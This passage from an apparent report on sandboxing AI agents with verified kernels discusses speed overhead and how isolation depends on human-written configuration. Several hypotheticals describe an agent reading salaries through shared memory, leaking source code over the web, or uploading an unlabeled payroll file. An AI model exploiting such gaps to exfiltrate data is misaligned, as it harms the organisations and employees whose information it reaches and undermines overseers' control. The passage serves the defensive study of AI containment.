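The limited evidence on speed is encouraging. *AgenTEE* (2026) found that an agent waits less than 5.15 percent longer for a language model when the hardware isolates them from each other than when both run as ordinary programs. That isolation was not formally verified, and the prototype had no GPU inside the isolated part. For seL4, a poster at the 2026 summit reported that the lock in its unverified multicore version adds around 50 percent to the time of critical kernel operations. But sending a message took only 224 cycles in 2009, or about 0.2 microseconds on a processor that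 runs a billion cycles a second, while a language model's answer often takes seconds. Speed is therefore probably not what keeps agents off seL4, and the shortage of drivers and ready-made software is a more plausible reason.

### The policy behind the barrier

All of these guarantees depend on a configuration that people choose. If an engineer adds a line to the LionsOS system description file that lets the coding agent share memory with the payroll program, the agent can read everyone's salary, even though every theorem about seL4 is still true. In L3M, a person can give one agent both the company's source code and access to any website. The agent could then leak the code, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M does not reject this configuration.

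Proofs about a policy can catch some of these mistakes. An engineer who tries to prove with Tether that the agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file will find out if a rule allows it. But someone must first label the sensitive files. If the payroll file has no label, the proof succeeds and the agent can upload the file.

The configuration may also differ from the one people intended. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected test environments to the open internet when they should have had no access. A verified kernel would also have enforced that faulty configuration. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run them with no sandbox at all.
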